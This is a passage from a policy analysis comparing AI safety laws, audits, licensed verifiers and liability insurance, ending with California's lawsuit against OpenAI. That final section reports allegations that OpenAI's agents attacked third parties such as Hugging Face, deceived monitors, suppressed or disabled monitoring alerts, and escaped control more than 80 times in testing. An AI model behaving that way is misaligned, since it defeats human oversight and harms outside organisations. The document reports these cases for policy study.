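The exception for similar models saves money on minor updates, but it relies on the developer's own judgement that the new model is no riskier, and no outside evaluator will be there to notice if that judgement is wrong. The exception for a shortage of evaluators resembles the US defence department's reason for suspending outside security assessments. Under the code, the developer is at least expected to account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the marketplace's staff know that a developer has used this exception, they should go back to the probability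 they held before they expected an audit.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, including by supplying misleading information in response to a request. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a developer with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million. As in California, a developer that took reasonable care and was still wrong has a defence. The Commission can also test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

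Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of September 2026 with President Trump. NDTV Profit reported that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the executives at that month's White House meeting as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

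| Instrument | What must the developer state? | Who checks? | What can a false statement cost? | Does access depend on the answer? | What happens in doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, a report on each model, internal risks and serious incidents | State officials, with no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation; reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | No | The release goes ahead, and the attorney general must prove a violation |
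| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State officials, with no required audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No | The release goes ahead |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus audit results | An outside auditor, every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No | The release goes ahead, and the next audit may find the problem |
| EU AI Act and code | A framework and a report to the AI Office on each high-risk model | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with two exceptions | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not at release, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The developer judges whether the risk is acceptable |
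| White House Accord | That it has internal controls and outside auditing | An outside auditor | Nothing under the accord | No | The company decides |

### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

All five instruments let a developer proceed unless someone challenges it. In aviation, by contrast, an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to persuade the regulator that its safeguards work, so missing evidence would count against the developer. Under the current AI laws, officials must show that something is wrong, often with evidence that only the developer holds, and the public bears the risk in the meantime.

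In the earlier example, 150 of the 850 honest developers have failing safeguards. If all 850 release their models and nobody intervenes, the average result is a loss of about 7.6, and outsiders suffer most of the harm. If a regulator refuses them all, nobody is harmed, but the developers and their customers give up an average benefit of 8.2.

Letting developers proceed can still be the better rule if officials act quickly. Assuming officials never wrongly stop a developer whose safeguards work, immediate release is better than blanket refusal if they catch more than about 48% of failing safeguards before any harm occurs. An approval rule using the stronger audit described earlier would be worth about 4.6 per developer before the auditor's fee. Immediate release would match that if officials caught about 77% of the failures in time.

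They would find that hard for the failures that matter most here. OpenAI and Anthropic took between nine days and three months to discover that their agents had attacked other organisations, and state officials see much less than the developers do. The Illinois audit would help, but if a filter fails at a random time between yearly audits, it will leak for six months on average before the next one.

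Approval rules also have serious drawbacks. They would keep out of the market a developer that has good safeguards but no accepted way to prove they work, and small developers would find the evidence hardest to afford. Officials may demand more certainty than the potential losses justify, because they may face a public inquiry if they wrongly approve a model, while few people notice when a useful model is never released. The case for requiring approval is strongest where a failure can't be undone and lab tests can supply the evidence.

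### Licensed private verifiers

Governments have few people who can judge a biology filter or a developer's monitoring system. Several American proposals would have the state license private experts to do it. In September 2026 California passed two laws of this kind. AB 1405 requires anyone selling certain AI audits to register with the state from 2029. It covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

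Neither law requires developers to buy an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order bringing some deadlines forward. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and open the register later that year. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside developers, having IVOs verify safety frameworks, and extending incident reports to cover loss of control.

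AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contains the most useful rule for a relying party. An auditor's report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This rule would help readers avoid judging a whole company from one audited system. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to publish it. The marketplace should ask for the full report, because a developer could quote the conclusion and leave out the limitations.

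Lawmakers also reduced the legal protection that an audit would give a developer. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version gave a certified developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. The final law says only that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is an improvement, because stronger protection would have weakened the developer's reason to find problems that its auditor had missed.

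The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require more. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes the bill's levels of requirements. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits of whether they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the developer uses the model internally, which would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit.

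Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It could therefore displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place if Congress passed it before 2028.

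Supporters think private verifiers would understand the technology better than officials and adapt to it faster. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea, argues that legislators should set adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as the one public standard and let licensed verifiers compete on methods. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. The argument about speed is a good one, since a statute that named today's tests would soon be obsolete. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

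The threat of losing a licence is a weak discipline on verifiers, because someone first has to discover that a verifier was wrong. A verifier that approved a filter with a 1% yearly chance of a visible disaster would have about a 90% chance of keeping a clean record for ten years. The government would therefore need to repeat some of the verifier's tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, instead of waiting for harm.

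### Developers who hire their own referees

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its verifier, so strict verifiers could lose clients to lenient ones. The Gujarat trial supports this objection.

California's laws deal with part of the problem. An IVO can accept payment at market rates but can't let the amount depend on its findings. A registered auditor can't audit its own work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. But a verifier on a flat fee still wants the developer to hire it again next year. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law prohibits individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they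 are working on the audit.

The institute proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments of developers. An advantage over fines is that an insurer would care about a developer's ability as well as its honesty, because the insurer would have to pay for honest failures too.

Insurers would still have no financial reason to prevent losses above their coverage limit. Suppose a disaster would do $10 billion in harm, the insurer's share is capped at $500 million, and a $1 million inspection would halve the chance of a disaster. If the chance without an inspection is 1% a year, the inspection saves the insurer $2.5 million on average, so the insurer would pay for it. If the chance is 0.1%, the inspection saves the insurer only $250,000 on average, so the insurer would skip it, even though it would save the public as a whole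 $5 million. Insurers also pay nothing for an attack that nobody traces to the model. Mandatory insurance should work best for frequent, visible failures, with public inspections covering rare and extreme ones.

Another proposed remedy is mandatory government review of the most advanced models. The newsletter reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants this and considers third-party audits insufficient by themselves. Government review would remove reviewers' commercial incentive to please developers, though the government would still need to find enough experts. A cheaper change, which California's two laws do not make, would be to keep private verifiers but have the state assign them at random and pay them from a common fund, with repeat tests on a sample.

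Even an independent verifier may not be competent. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because it sets no minimum experience for an IVO and doesn't require independent validation of an IVO's methods. The state's official label could give weak auditors undeserved credibility. The alliance also feared that companies would feel pressure to buy audits to protect themselves in court, and it preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments. Its objection about competence is sound, and the state could still address it in the criteria due in 2027. But companies usually carry out impact assessments themselves, so relying on them would again mean trusting developers' claims about their own safety.

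### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also used older laws against a developer whose safeguards failed. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

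Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about the safety and security of its development and testing were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that OpenAI in fact developed models that ignore instructions, try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour and attack third parties. The state says OpenAI acted knowingly. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

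OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

A developer that sincerely overestimates its safeguards might be liable under California's Unfair Competition Law for a misleading safety promise that SB 53 would excuse as an honest and reasonable mistake. California courts have long held that a practice can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the business didn't intend to deceive anyone. The same reasoning could apply to a company that publicly claimed to follow the White House Accord and didn't, although the accord itself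 is unenforceable.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The penalties would total only $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, but far more if it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. An order to change its practices might affect OpenAI's enforcement capacity more than either sum, provided that someone checked whether the company had complied.

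Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, a figure that comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI loses mainly because it counted and admitted those failures, other developers will have a reason to keep poorer records. A loss based on its promising safeguards it knew it couldn't enforce would instead give them a reason to promise only what they can enforce.
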